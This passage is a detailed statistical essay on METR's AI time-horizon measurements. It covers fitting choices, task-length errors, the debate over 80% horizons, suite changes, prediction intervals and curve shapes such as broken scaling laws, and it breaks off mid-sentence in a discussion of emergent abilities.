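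METR's analysis of its own modelling choices showed that the logistic curve can distort the results. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. Maximum likelihood fitting heavily penalises a curve that gives these failures a very low probability, so the best fit is a flatter curve that gives them a higher one.

METR demonstrated this by editing the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edited results were better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

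METR then tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. Some used curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, and others smoothed the success rates. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted the results on it from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it beats METR's standard curve on almost every measure. This curve puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours.

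The table shows how some of METR's alternative analyses change the estimates for this model. Most other models' estimates change less, because their horizons are further from the length of the suite's longest tasks.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve, after the March correction | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
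| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, and adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could train on them. Removing them changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10% but lowers Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every one. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the successes were probably genuine. If so, the drop mainly shows how much a few long tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

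METR is less certain about the errors in task lengths than about any other part of its analysis. It estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Because of these errors, the tasks with the longest recorded lengths will tend to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated, which inflates the 50% horizons of models that can do them.

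To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to error-free lengths. This correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, but METR cannot rule out reductions as small as zero or as large as 60%. A cruder check, which capped task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

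The backward extrapolation made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. An error that inflates only the latest points makes recent progress look faster than it was. A 36% reduction is about 0.64 of a doubling, or four and a half months of progress if horizons double every seven months.

Errors in the timings have the opposite effect on 80% horizons, which METR thinks should perhaps be about 20% longer. Some conventions also affect every model's horizon. Using the ordinary average of the human times instead of the geometric mean would make the measured task lengths about 25% longer, and timing only the best engineers would make them shorter.

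### Running out of long tasks

The errors matter most for the newest models because the suite has few long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), people took 8 hours or less on most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons. By February 2026, the best models could do almost all of the expanded 1.1 suite.

When a model passes most of the long tasks, its few failures give little information about the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. A bootstrap sample that omits some of those failures can produce a far longer horizon. The confidence intervals used to extend by a factor of about two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes and the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of 2.7 below and 4.2 above. The upper end for Claude Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, more than twice the length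 of the longest task, so it depended entirely on how the fitted curve continues beyond the data.

These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but not from the choice of curve or errors in task lengths. Most of METR's alternative estimates still fall inside them. But the 50% horizon in the last row of the table is very close to 5.3 hours, the lower end of the published interval, even before accounting for the choice of tasks.

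The difference between two models' horizons is somewhat more certain than either horizon, because both models attempted the same tasks and an unusually easy set would have raised both. METR still says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. It issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart.

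### Is a longer task a harder one?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They used an item response model, which estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the test-takers together from the passes and failures. In their version,

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − β · difficulty,

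and the difficulty of a task is a smooth function of its human time, plus random amounts for its family and for the task itself. The function cannot fall as tasks get longer, but it can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others.

The fitted function is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so the reanalysis substantially changed the estimated horizons of several GPT-4-era models, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

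Nguyen and Fithian tested the new model on task families left out of the fit, and it predicted better than the same-slope logistic curve on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, while the curves nearly coincided for the strongest AI models. The correction therefore changes the earlier points on the trend more than the latest ones.

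After rescaling, Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own horizon estimates did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of the length of task a model can complete.

Difficulty could also rise very slowly or very sharply with task length among tasks longer than a day. If it barely rises between 30 and 300 hours, a modest improvement in models could raise horizons from one to the other. If it rises sharply, horizons could stall while models keep improving. We cannot tell from results on shorter tasks which will happen. Human time also does not always predict difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time had little relation to AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos.

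### The dispute over 80% horizons

The critiques that Nguyen and Fithian cite include a February 2026 reanalysis, which argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The argument depends on what an 80% horizon means when tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. It could be the length at which a model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts across all tasks of that length.

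Suppose a third of the tasks of a given length are of average difficulty, and the model has an 80% chance of completing each one. Another third are easier, with a 97% chance, and the rest are harder by the same amount on the log-odds scale, with a 33% chance. The model's average success rate is therefore 70%, because the hard tasks lower it by more than the easy ones raise it. This makes the 80% horizon across all tasks shorter than the 80% horizon for tasks of average difficulty. At 50%, the same differences in difficulty cancel out, so the two horizons are equal.

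The reanalysis found that four differently shaped trends fitted the data about equally well. It also estimated a very wide spread in task difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its estimate of the 80% horizon was 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty but less than one minute across all tasks, compared with the figure of about 15 minutes that METR had published. Practical uses depend on the success rate across all tasks, so the critic concluded that METR's figure was far too high.

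METR's researchers replied that their curve already reflects the spread in difficulty. They fit it to every task at each length, and the mix of hard and easy tasks makes the curve shallower, which shortens the 80% horizon. The critic accepted that METR was not measuring success on tasks of average difficulty, but doubted that its simple curve properly captured average success across all tasks.

METR's researchers also suggested that the critic's estimates were so low because the reanalysis treated expert guesses of task length like real timings. Errors in the guesses would then look like differences in difficulty. A METR statistician who separated the two, and also averaged across tasks, got 80% horizons about twice as long as the published ones.

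METR's other checks also mostly gave longer 80% horizons. Using the alternative curves lengthened them by up to 100% for recent models, and adjusting for errors in task lengths also lengthened them, but removing the public tasks shortened many. The published 80% horizons therefore seem more likely to be too short by a factor of up to two than too long by a factor of ten.

### Why the doubling time is more robust

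ErnestScribbler's reanalysis barely changed the doubling time, but allowing for errors in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If someone gives up after five hours, that is evidence that the task takes more than five hours, but METR averaged only the successful times. METR left out the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

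If every task takes 1.4 times as long as recorded, every horizon rises by the same factor. On a logarithmic axis, the whole trend moves up and its slope stays the same. The doubling time changes only if that factor grows or shrinks with task length.

Suppose the true length of a task is proportional to the recorded length raised to a power γ. The true doubling time is then the measured one divided by γ. If a twofold error builds up steadily over a 10,000-fold range of lengths, roughly the range of METR's tasks, γ is about 0.92 or 1.08. A measured doubling time of seven months would then mean a true doubling time of 7.6 or 6.5 months.

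These errors can distort recent trends more, because recent trends cover a narrower range of task lengths. If the same twofold error builds up between tasks of 1 hour and 10 hours, γ is about 0.7 or 1.3, and the true doubling time behind a measured four months could be anything from 3.1 to 5.7 months. METR acknowledges that most of its longer tasks lack human timings, so systematic errors in the estimates could have led it to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

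One such error would arise if stronger professionals were timed on the harder tasks. The recorded lengths of those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without data on who attempted which tasks, and has asked METR for that data.

The doubling time also depends on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed, whose own success rate falls as tasks get longer. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

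The new horizon is the point where two falling curves cross, one for the model and one for people. If the curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in the model moves the crossing a long way. The human curve also depends on the failures that METR considers unreliable, so the 1.9-month figure is weaker evidence about the pace of progress than the 6.8-month one. But the comparison shows that the doubling time depends on how the horizon is defined.

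### Joining old tests to new ones

Longer trends usually combine results from several versions of a test. METR thinks the tasks it added in Time Horizon 1.1 probably differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones (METR, 2026). The measured doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on the new one.

The new estimate of the doubling time over the whole period is within the old confidence interval. METR points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so their estimates should differ less than that.

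*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the two versions using seven models that METR had measured on both. A plot of new against old horizons on logarithmic axes had a fitted slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite changed every horizon by the same factor. At the fitted slope, an improvement that doubled the horizon on the old suite would multiply it by about 2.3 on the new one.

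This agrees well with METR's figures, since 109 days divided by 1.206 is about 90 days. A chart that used old-suite results for earlier models and new-suite results for later ones would show progress speeding up by about a fifth, even if the models had improved at a constant rate. An analyst can avoid this by running all the models on the same suite, or by using models measured on both suites to convert the results.

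Seven models are too few for a precise conversion. Costa calculates that with a sample this small, the slope would have to differ from 1 by about 25% for the difference to be reliably detected, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. The fit also treats the old horizons as exact, which tends to make the estimated slope too low.

The choice of scale adds to the uncertainty. Costa also linked two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using six models' scores on both. The same scores gave a slope of 0.98 on a log-odds scale, 1.31 on plain percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. A slope of 0.98 would suggest a simple shift in difficulty, and 1.98 a complete change of scale.

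The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR must therefore again join results from different sets of tasks. The new tasks should help to measure the strongest models, but the times people would need to complete them are estimates.

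### Many points from one source

Relating horizons to training computation is even harder, because few systems have public figures for both. Costa assembled public records of 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Of these, 43 had an estimate of training computation and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both. The overlap is small because developers of closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, rarely disclose how much computation they use for training. Estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had an estimate of training computation, but none had a horizon.

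Part of this gap comes from the change of test. Costa used results from Time Horizon 1.1, but METR added several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, in 2025, before version 1.1 came out, according to its log of updates. Using those results would require converting them between versions, which is uncertain.

A curve through the seven systems would be weak evidence of how capability depends on computation, because the systems come from a narrow period and the newer ones also had better algorithms and training data. The missing values are also concentrated among the newest closed models, which matter most for forecasts of danger.

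Costa also counted the results by source and found that METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record, or 73%. By a standard measure, the record is as concentrated as one drawn equally from 1.85 sources. Reporting a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems would give exactly 52 results, and both of a system's horizons come from a single fitted curve.

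The measurements of the 26 systems are not independent, because METR tested the systems on largely the same tasks, used the same human timings and fitted the same type of curve. If half of the variance in each measurement's error came from these shared causes, averaging all 26 would almost eliminate the other half but leave the shared half. The average would then be about as accurate as the average of two independent measurements.

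A shared error that raises every point equally doesn't change the slope of a trend, but one that affects only part of the range can distort it. The horizons of the strongest models all depend on the same few long tasks. If METR has overestimated how long those tasks take, the latest points will all be too high, and the trend will seem to accelerate. Adding more models of similar strength would make the acceleration look better established without providing any new evidence about the tasks.

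A confidence interval for the slope should allow for this. One way is to draw a new set of task families, recompute every model's horizon from that set, refit the trend, and repeat. This accounts for chance in which tasks METR included, but not for errors common to all of them, such as a bias in how experts estimate the length of long tasks. Detecting those errors would take a second organisation that measured the same models over several years with its own tasks and human timings. Costa found no public record of such a programme.

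## How far a few data points can reach

METR's records contain tens of thousands of attempts at tasks, but its trend line is fitted to one point per model. Nguyen and Fithian note that the growth rate comes entirely from that line, because METR estimates each model's time horizon without using release dates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon with data from 12 frontier models. More attempts by the same models would make each point more precise but would not increase the number of points.

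### The margin around a straight-line forecast

Suppose a forecaster plots the logarithm of the horizon, in doublings, against the release date and fits a line by least squares. For a new model released at time x₀, the 95% prediction interval is

ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Here ŷ is the height of the line at x₀, n is the number of models, the xᵢ are their release dates and x̄ is the average release date.

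The noise, s, is the typical vertical distance between a model and the line. To calculate it, the forecaster adds up the squared distances, divides by n − 2 and takes the square root. Dividing by n would make s too small, because a fitted line always passes closer to its own points than the true line does. The multiplier t allows for the error in estimating s. It is 1.96 with unlimited data, 2.45 with eight models and 3.18 with five.

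Each of the three terms under the square root represents a source of error. The 1 represents the scatter of the new model around the line, and the 1/n represents uncertainty about the line's height at the centre of the data. The last term represents uncertainty about the slope, and it grows with the square of the distance between the forecast date and the centre.

For example, suppose eight models came out at even intervals over 24 months, with a scatter of 0.5 doublings (a factor of about 1.4) and a fitted doubling time of 4 months. The forecast is for a model released 24 months after the last of the eight, when the line is six doublings, or 64-fold, higher. That date is 36 months from the centre of the data, and 36² is 1,296. The squared distances of the eight release dates from the centre add up to about 494. The terms under the root are therefore 1, 0.125 and 2.625, which add up to 3.75,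 and the square root is 1.94.

The margin is 2.45 × 0.5 × 1.94, or 2.37 doublings, which is a factor of about 5 in either direction. The 95% interval for growth therefore runs from about 12 to 330-fold. Most of this width comes from uncertainty in the slope, since the eight models only narrow the doubling time to between 3.3 and 5.1 months.

The interval is just as wide when expressed as a date. A model at the top of the range would reach the 64-fold level about 16 months after the last data point, while one at the bottom would take about 36 months.

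The table shows how the margin depends on the number of models, if they cover the same 24 months and have the same scatter.

| Models | t | Margin in doublings | Margin as a factor | 95% interval for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.18 | 3.49 | 11 | 6-fold to 720-fold |
| 8 | 2.45 | 2.37 | 5 | 12-fold to 330-fold |
| 20 | 2.10 | 1.58 | 3 | 21-fold to 190-fold |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 0.98 | 2 | 32-fold to 130-fold |

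For a given number of models and amount of scatter, the margin depends on the ratio of the forecast's length to the length of the data. With eight models, the margin is a factor of 3.6 when the forecast is half as long as the data, for example one year ahead from two years of data or two years ahead from four. It is about 5 when the two lengths are equal and about 12 when the forecast is twice as long.

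These figures all assume that the true path is a straight line on the logarithmic axis, during the observed period and after it. They also assume that the models' errors are independent, follow a bell curve and have the same typical size throughout. The formula does not account for the possibility that the path isn't a straight line, so the true uncertainty will usually be larger than the calculated margin.

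### Why eight models can count as three

Capability trends break the assumption of independence in several ways. One is that forecasters usually fit the line only to models that set a record. Of the 33 models METR had measured with its original suite, 17 were state of the art when released. When it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated only 14 models, 11 of them state of the art. It skipped some of the others because they were too far from the frontier to affect the trend.

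Record-setters are a sensible choice for forecasting danger, because the danger will probably come first from the best models. But a model is more likely to set a record if luck inflated its measured score. If ten equally capable models had measured horizons that scattered by 0.5 doublings, the best result would on average be about 0.8 doublings above its true value. This wouldn't affect the slope if the same number of models competed at every date. But as developers release more models, each record is the best of a larger number, which makes the line slightly too steep. Leaving out the models that fell short also removes many of the low points, which makes s too small and the prediction interval too narrow.

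Some of the best models may also be missing from METR's chart. METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record, because it can't test every release. In mid-2026, its list of recent models without a horizon estimate included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

Another problem is that successive models are often related. A developer reuses data and methods, so if one model is above the trend, the next probably will be too. Some data points may even be versions of the same model. dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two unreleased models in a METR chart of capability scores for Anthropic's models had the same dates as public ones. dprkay took them to be different checkpoints (saved versions) of the same pre-trained models. The scores in each pair differed by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's fitted pace, so the second model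 in each pair adds little information about the trend.

The loss of information can be large. Suppose that in the example above, each model's distance from the line has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous model's. The eight models then determine the slope only about as precisely as three independent models released at the beginning, middle and end of the same 24 months would. Statisticians describe this by saying that the effective sample size is smaller than the number of observations.

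Data points that share a test distort the slope less than data points that share a developer, because errors in the test tend to shift all the horizons together. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, and they are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

Forecasters also often choose the start date after seeing the data. A short window ending at the present contains few points and covers little time, though it looks more relevant. If the forecaster in the example used only the last four models, the 95% interval for the slope would run from no growth to a doubling every 1.9 months. Someone who tries several start dates and reports the most striking result will often find an apparent change of pace in a steady trend.

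The same caution applies to single models that seem to depart from a trend. Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 was above the long-run line, with a p-value of 0.006. That is strong evidence if they would have tested o3 whatever its score, perhaps because it was the newest model. But if they would have singled out any of 12 independent models for an equally large deviation, the chance of finding at least one by chance alone would be about 7%.

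Short windows of data can also hide real changes. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found faster growth on three measures but not on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. Only about one year of the WeirdML V2 data came from before reasoning models, which work through problems at length before answering. The analysis therefore had limited power to detect a change on that benchmark, and finding no acceleration there is weak evidence that none occurred.

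### METR's changing estimates

METR has published doubling times ranging from about seven months to less than three months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of time window. The first row of the table comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the other rows come from METR's January 2026 update, which used models released up to late 2025.

| Window | Task suite | Frontier models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
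|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 12 | 207 days | 166–240 |
| Since 2019 | Original | 17 | 196 days | 162–223 |
| Since 2023 | Original | Fewer than 17 | 165 days | 129–211 |
| Since 2023 | 1.1 | At most 11 | 131 days | 107–161 |
| Since 2024 | Original | Fewer than 17 | 109 days | Not given |
| Since 2024 | 1.1 | Fewer than 11 | 89 days | Not given |

METR's first report in 2025 suggested that the pace had been faster since 2024, with a doubling every three to five months, based on only six models. The current version of the paper has seven models from that period, and Kwa and colleagues say they have low confidence in the trend because there are so few.

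Other estimates from 2025 show how unstable such short trends are. Kwa and colleagues obtained a doubling time of 143 days using the models of 2024. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to then. The two estimates for 2024 differ by almost 30%, although both describe progress on METR's tasks.

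In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is longer than the 89 days in the January update, but the difference is weak evidence of a slowdown. The January interval for the trend since 2023 allowed for an error of about 20% in the growth rate. The same relative error would give the 89-day figure a range of about 73 to 110 days, and its error should be larger because it comes from a shorter window. The models and tasks had also changed by November.

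The gap between about 200 days and about 110 is harder to attribute to chance, but the figures are averages over different periods, so they can all be correct. This does not establish whether the faster pace will last.

The published intervals also leave out some of the statistical error. METR's bootstrap keeps the same models throughout, so the intervals show how much the slope might change with different tasks, but not how much it might change if different models had been released.

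Long windows also have a weakness. The slope since 2019 depends heavily on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which provide most of the spread in release dates because they are the only models from before 2023. METR never measured them on the 1.1 suite, and its update combined their old horizons with new ones for later models. GPT-2 could not run on METR's longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a score of zero on them. They considered this reasonable because GPT-3, a much stronger model, had also scored zero.

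Kwa and colleagues partly addressed this concern by fitting a trend to models from 2023 to 2025, leaving out the very short tasks designed for older models, and extending the line backwards. The extended line agreed with the trend since 2019.

### Removing tasks from the analysis

A critic of the original paper tested whether the trend held in the best data alone by re-estimating it with only the 32 tasks, out of 170, that METR had kept fully private. Models were therefore unlikely to have seen these tasks in training. A METR researcher who had worked on the paper replied with several similar analyses.

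The researcher first put back the 66 very short tasks, which take people 1 to 30 seconds and were also private. The doubling time was then about eight months, close to the original result. Adding RE-Bench as well, seven machine-learning tasks that each take eight hours, gave a similar forecast date for a one-month horizon but much wider error bars.

Without either set, the program stopped because the slope was sometimes negative. The researcher suppressed the errors and used the 2024–2025 trend, which gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to mid-2047 for the arrival of a one-month horizon. The paper's main 80% interval was about two years wide and centred on mid-2029.

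The researcher argued that the critic's approach had discarded almost all of the paper's statistical power. Using 32 tasks instead of 170 multiplies the error by about √(170/32), or 2.3. The private tasks were also too hard for any model before GPT-4, so dropping the short tasks shortened the trend to about two years, a third of the original period, which triples the error in the slope. Together these changes multiply the error by 6.9.

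This is why the interval became so wide, so the private tasks provide no real evidence against the published trend, but little evidence for it either. The researcher called the 2026–2047 result consistent with the paper but "pretty uninformative", and an interval that wide would be consistent with almost any forecast. Among private tasks shorter than an hour, it was hard to tell whether longer tasks were any harder for the models. The researcher therefore doubted that the time horizon works at all with so few tasks.

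The published trend thus depends on the short tasks, which have flaws of their own. For example, Claude wrote many of them. The researcher argued in defence that a different test would probably not make the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 ten times longer or shorter.

Even a tenfold error in GPT-2's horizon would have a limited effect on the slope. GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds and o3's was 110 minutes, a difference of 11.7 doublings over about six years, or one every 6.2 months. If GPT-2's true horizon were 20 seconds, the doubling time would be 8.6 months, and if it were a fifth of a second, the doubling time would be 4.8 months. The same error in a trend covering only two years would change the slope three times as much. Weak data on old models is therefore worth including, provided the trend has been straight for the whole period.

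### What makes the forecast more precise

Testing each model on more tasks reduces the scatter that comes from measurement error. METR's January 2026 update increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. If measurement error accounts for half the variance of the scatter in the eight-model example, eliminating it would reduce the margin from a factor of about 5 to about 3. The rest of the scatter would remain because it reflects real differences between models.

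Such improvements are expensive. The METR researcher who answered the critic said that METR had spent over $150,000 on timing people on the original tasks, and had created only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars. In the 1.1 suite, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the lengths of the rest, so the added precision depends largely on those estimates.

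Retesting older models extends the period that a single test covers. It can also change the trend's slope, as happened when METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These and smaller changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

Retesting becomes harder as models age. Some older models are no longer publicly available, and testing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would require major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before they were withdrawn, but had to use its old testing system. Developers could help by keeping old models available to evaluators.

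Forecasters can also pool data from several domains, such as software, mathematics and hacking. A pooled analysis gives each domain its own level and assumes their growth rates are similar but not identical. Data from the other domains can then inform the forecast for a domain with few data points. METR has found similar exponential trends across domains, though with very different time horizons.

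Pooling data across domains helps less when their true growth rates differ more. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software faults, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks. They attribute part of the difference to annotators underestimating how long the easiest tasks take. If true growth rates typically vary by a third between domains, a forecast of the growth rate in an untested domain will typically be off by about a third, however precisely the others are measured. The domains are also measured on the same models, so their errors are not fully independent.

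When data are scarce, forecasters have to rely on prior beliefs, which are better stated as numbers. Suppose that before seeing any recent models, a forecaster expects 0.143 doublings a month, a doubling time of seven months, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Data from five recent models then give an estimate of 0.25 doublings a month, with a standard error of 0.026. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared uncertainty gives 0.227 doublings a month, or a doubling time of 4.4 months. If correlations between the models double the standard error, the combined doubling time becomes 5.2 months. Readers who disagree with the prior can repeat the calculation with their own.

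A forecaster can instead state percentiles for the final result. Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The eight-model example gives a 60% interval of 15 to 39 hours around the same median, one year after the last data point. Cotra's range was therefore about as wide as the statistical error of a short, steady trend, with almost no extra allowance for a change in the trend.

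## Curves that bend, break or level off

The shape of a trend hardly affects a forecast of a few months, but over a few years it can matter more than the statistical error in the slope.

### Three shapes with the same start

Suppose the next doubling of a time horizon takes 4 months. The doublings after that could also take 4 months each, or each could take 10% less time than the one before, or 10% more. If T is the length of the first doubling and r is the ratio of each doubling to the previous one, n doublings take

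T · (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

months, or simply nT if r is 1.

| Each later doubling | 3 doublings (8-fold) | 6 doublings (64-fold) | 10 doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 10.8 months | 18.7 months | 26 months |
| Equal | 12 months | 24 months | 40 months |
| 10% longer | 13.2 months | 30.9 months | 64 months |

After a year, the horizon has grown about 10-fold on the accelerating path, 8-fold on the steady one and 7-fold on the slowing one. These differences are smaller than the typical error in a single horizon estimate. The curvature is even harder to see, because on a logarithmic axis the accelerating path strays by at most 0.15 doublings, or 11%, from a straight line between its start and its one-year point. If individual models scatter by half a doubling, nobody could detect that bend from one year of data. Yet the accelerating path reaches ten doublings more than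 three years before the slowing one.

### Four trajectories through METR's data

Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026) is the reanalysis that started the dispute over 80% horizons. Moss fitted an item response model to METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and compared four curves for ability over time. A straight line means that horizons grow exponentially, with a fitted doubling time of 4.3 months. A quadratic lets the growth accelerate, a power law in time can bend either way, and an S-curve has a ceiling.

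Moss compared the fits by using each one to predict every result from the others, then adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual results. The four scores were within about 6 points of each other, which Moss treats as a tie. The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach two levels. The 125-year level comes from the AI Futures forecasts of automated coding.

| Trajectory | One month: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
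|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The first three mean dates for a one-month horizon fall within ten months of each other. For a 125-year horizon, about ten and a half doublings later, they span two years and seven months. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exact.

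The score is probably a poor test of the trend's shape, so the tie is weak evidence about it. Moss's model gives each AI system its own ability, which can lie above or below the trend. When one result is left out, the model can still estimate that ability from the system's other results, so its prediction hardly depends on the trend. A stricter test would leave out all the results of the newest systems and predict them from the systems' release dates.

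Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original paper, objected that Moss had left out the data from before METR's 1.1 suite, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa expected most of the rival shapes to fit that longer record badly, and guessed that the best fit would be an exponential or a power law that accelerates slightly. Moss then refitted all four shapes to the combined data, and their scores came even closer together, to within about 3 points.

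This doesn't fully answer Kwa, because comparing four curves with each other can't show whether all four fit badly. Moss reports a kink in the combined data around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which a single smooth trend fits poorly, but did not fit a line with a break. Part of the kink may come from combining two suites of tasks, since progress looks about a fifth faster on the newer one.

### A formula for breaks

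A break is a point at which the slope of a trend changes lastingly. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break, it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ · f).

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as training computation, and y is the measured performance, such as an error rate. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ sets the slope before the break. The break lies at x = d, c₁ is the change in slope, and f is the width of the transition. Each further break adds another bracket with its own three constants.

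When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1, leaving an ordinary power law with slope −c₀. When x is far above d, the 1 inside the bracket is negligible, so the bracket is close to (x/d)^(−c₁) and the slope, after subtracting a, is −(c₀ + c₁).

The width f determines how early the curve starts to depart from the old power law. If c₁ and f are both 1, the curve is already a third below the old power law at half the break's position. If f is 0.1 instead, the curve is 3% below at nine tenths of the break's position but only 0.01% below at half, a difference that no practical test of a language model could detect. The formula can therefore describe a sharp break after it has happened, but points from well before the break contain almost no information about it.

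Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers, averaging over more than 1,000 training runs at each data set size. The curve steepened sharply at about 415 training examples. They could forecast the rest of it only when their data included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed points up to 415. If training computation doubled every five and a half months, it would grow by the same proportion, from 415 to 720, in a little over four months.

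In their broader comparison with four simpler formulas, the formula gave the best extrapolation on 69% of image-recognition tasks and 75% of language tasks, while no other formula was best on more than 14%. But the points used for fitting generally included the region around a break, so these results concern extrapolation past a break that is already visible. The formula also has six constants to fit for one break and nine for two, which is feasible with hundreds of cheap training runs but not with a dozen frontier models. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) adds that a single best-fitting curve, even a broken one, doesn't show how uncertain the extrapolation is.

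### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) began the best-known debate about breaks. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 models' scores on a test of simple arithmetic stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations.

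Experts have also misjudged what would follow a flat trend. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about ten times as much computation, and it beat chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, each token is right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. If the tokens are independent,

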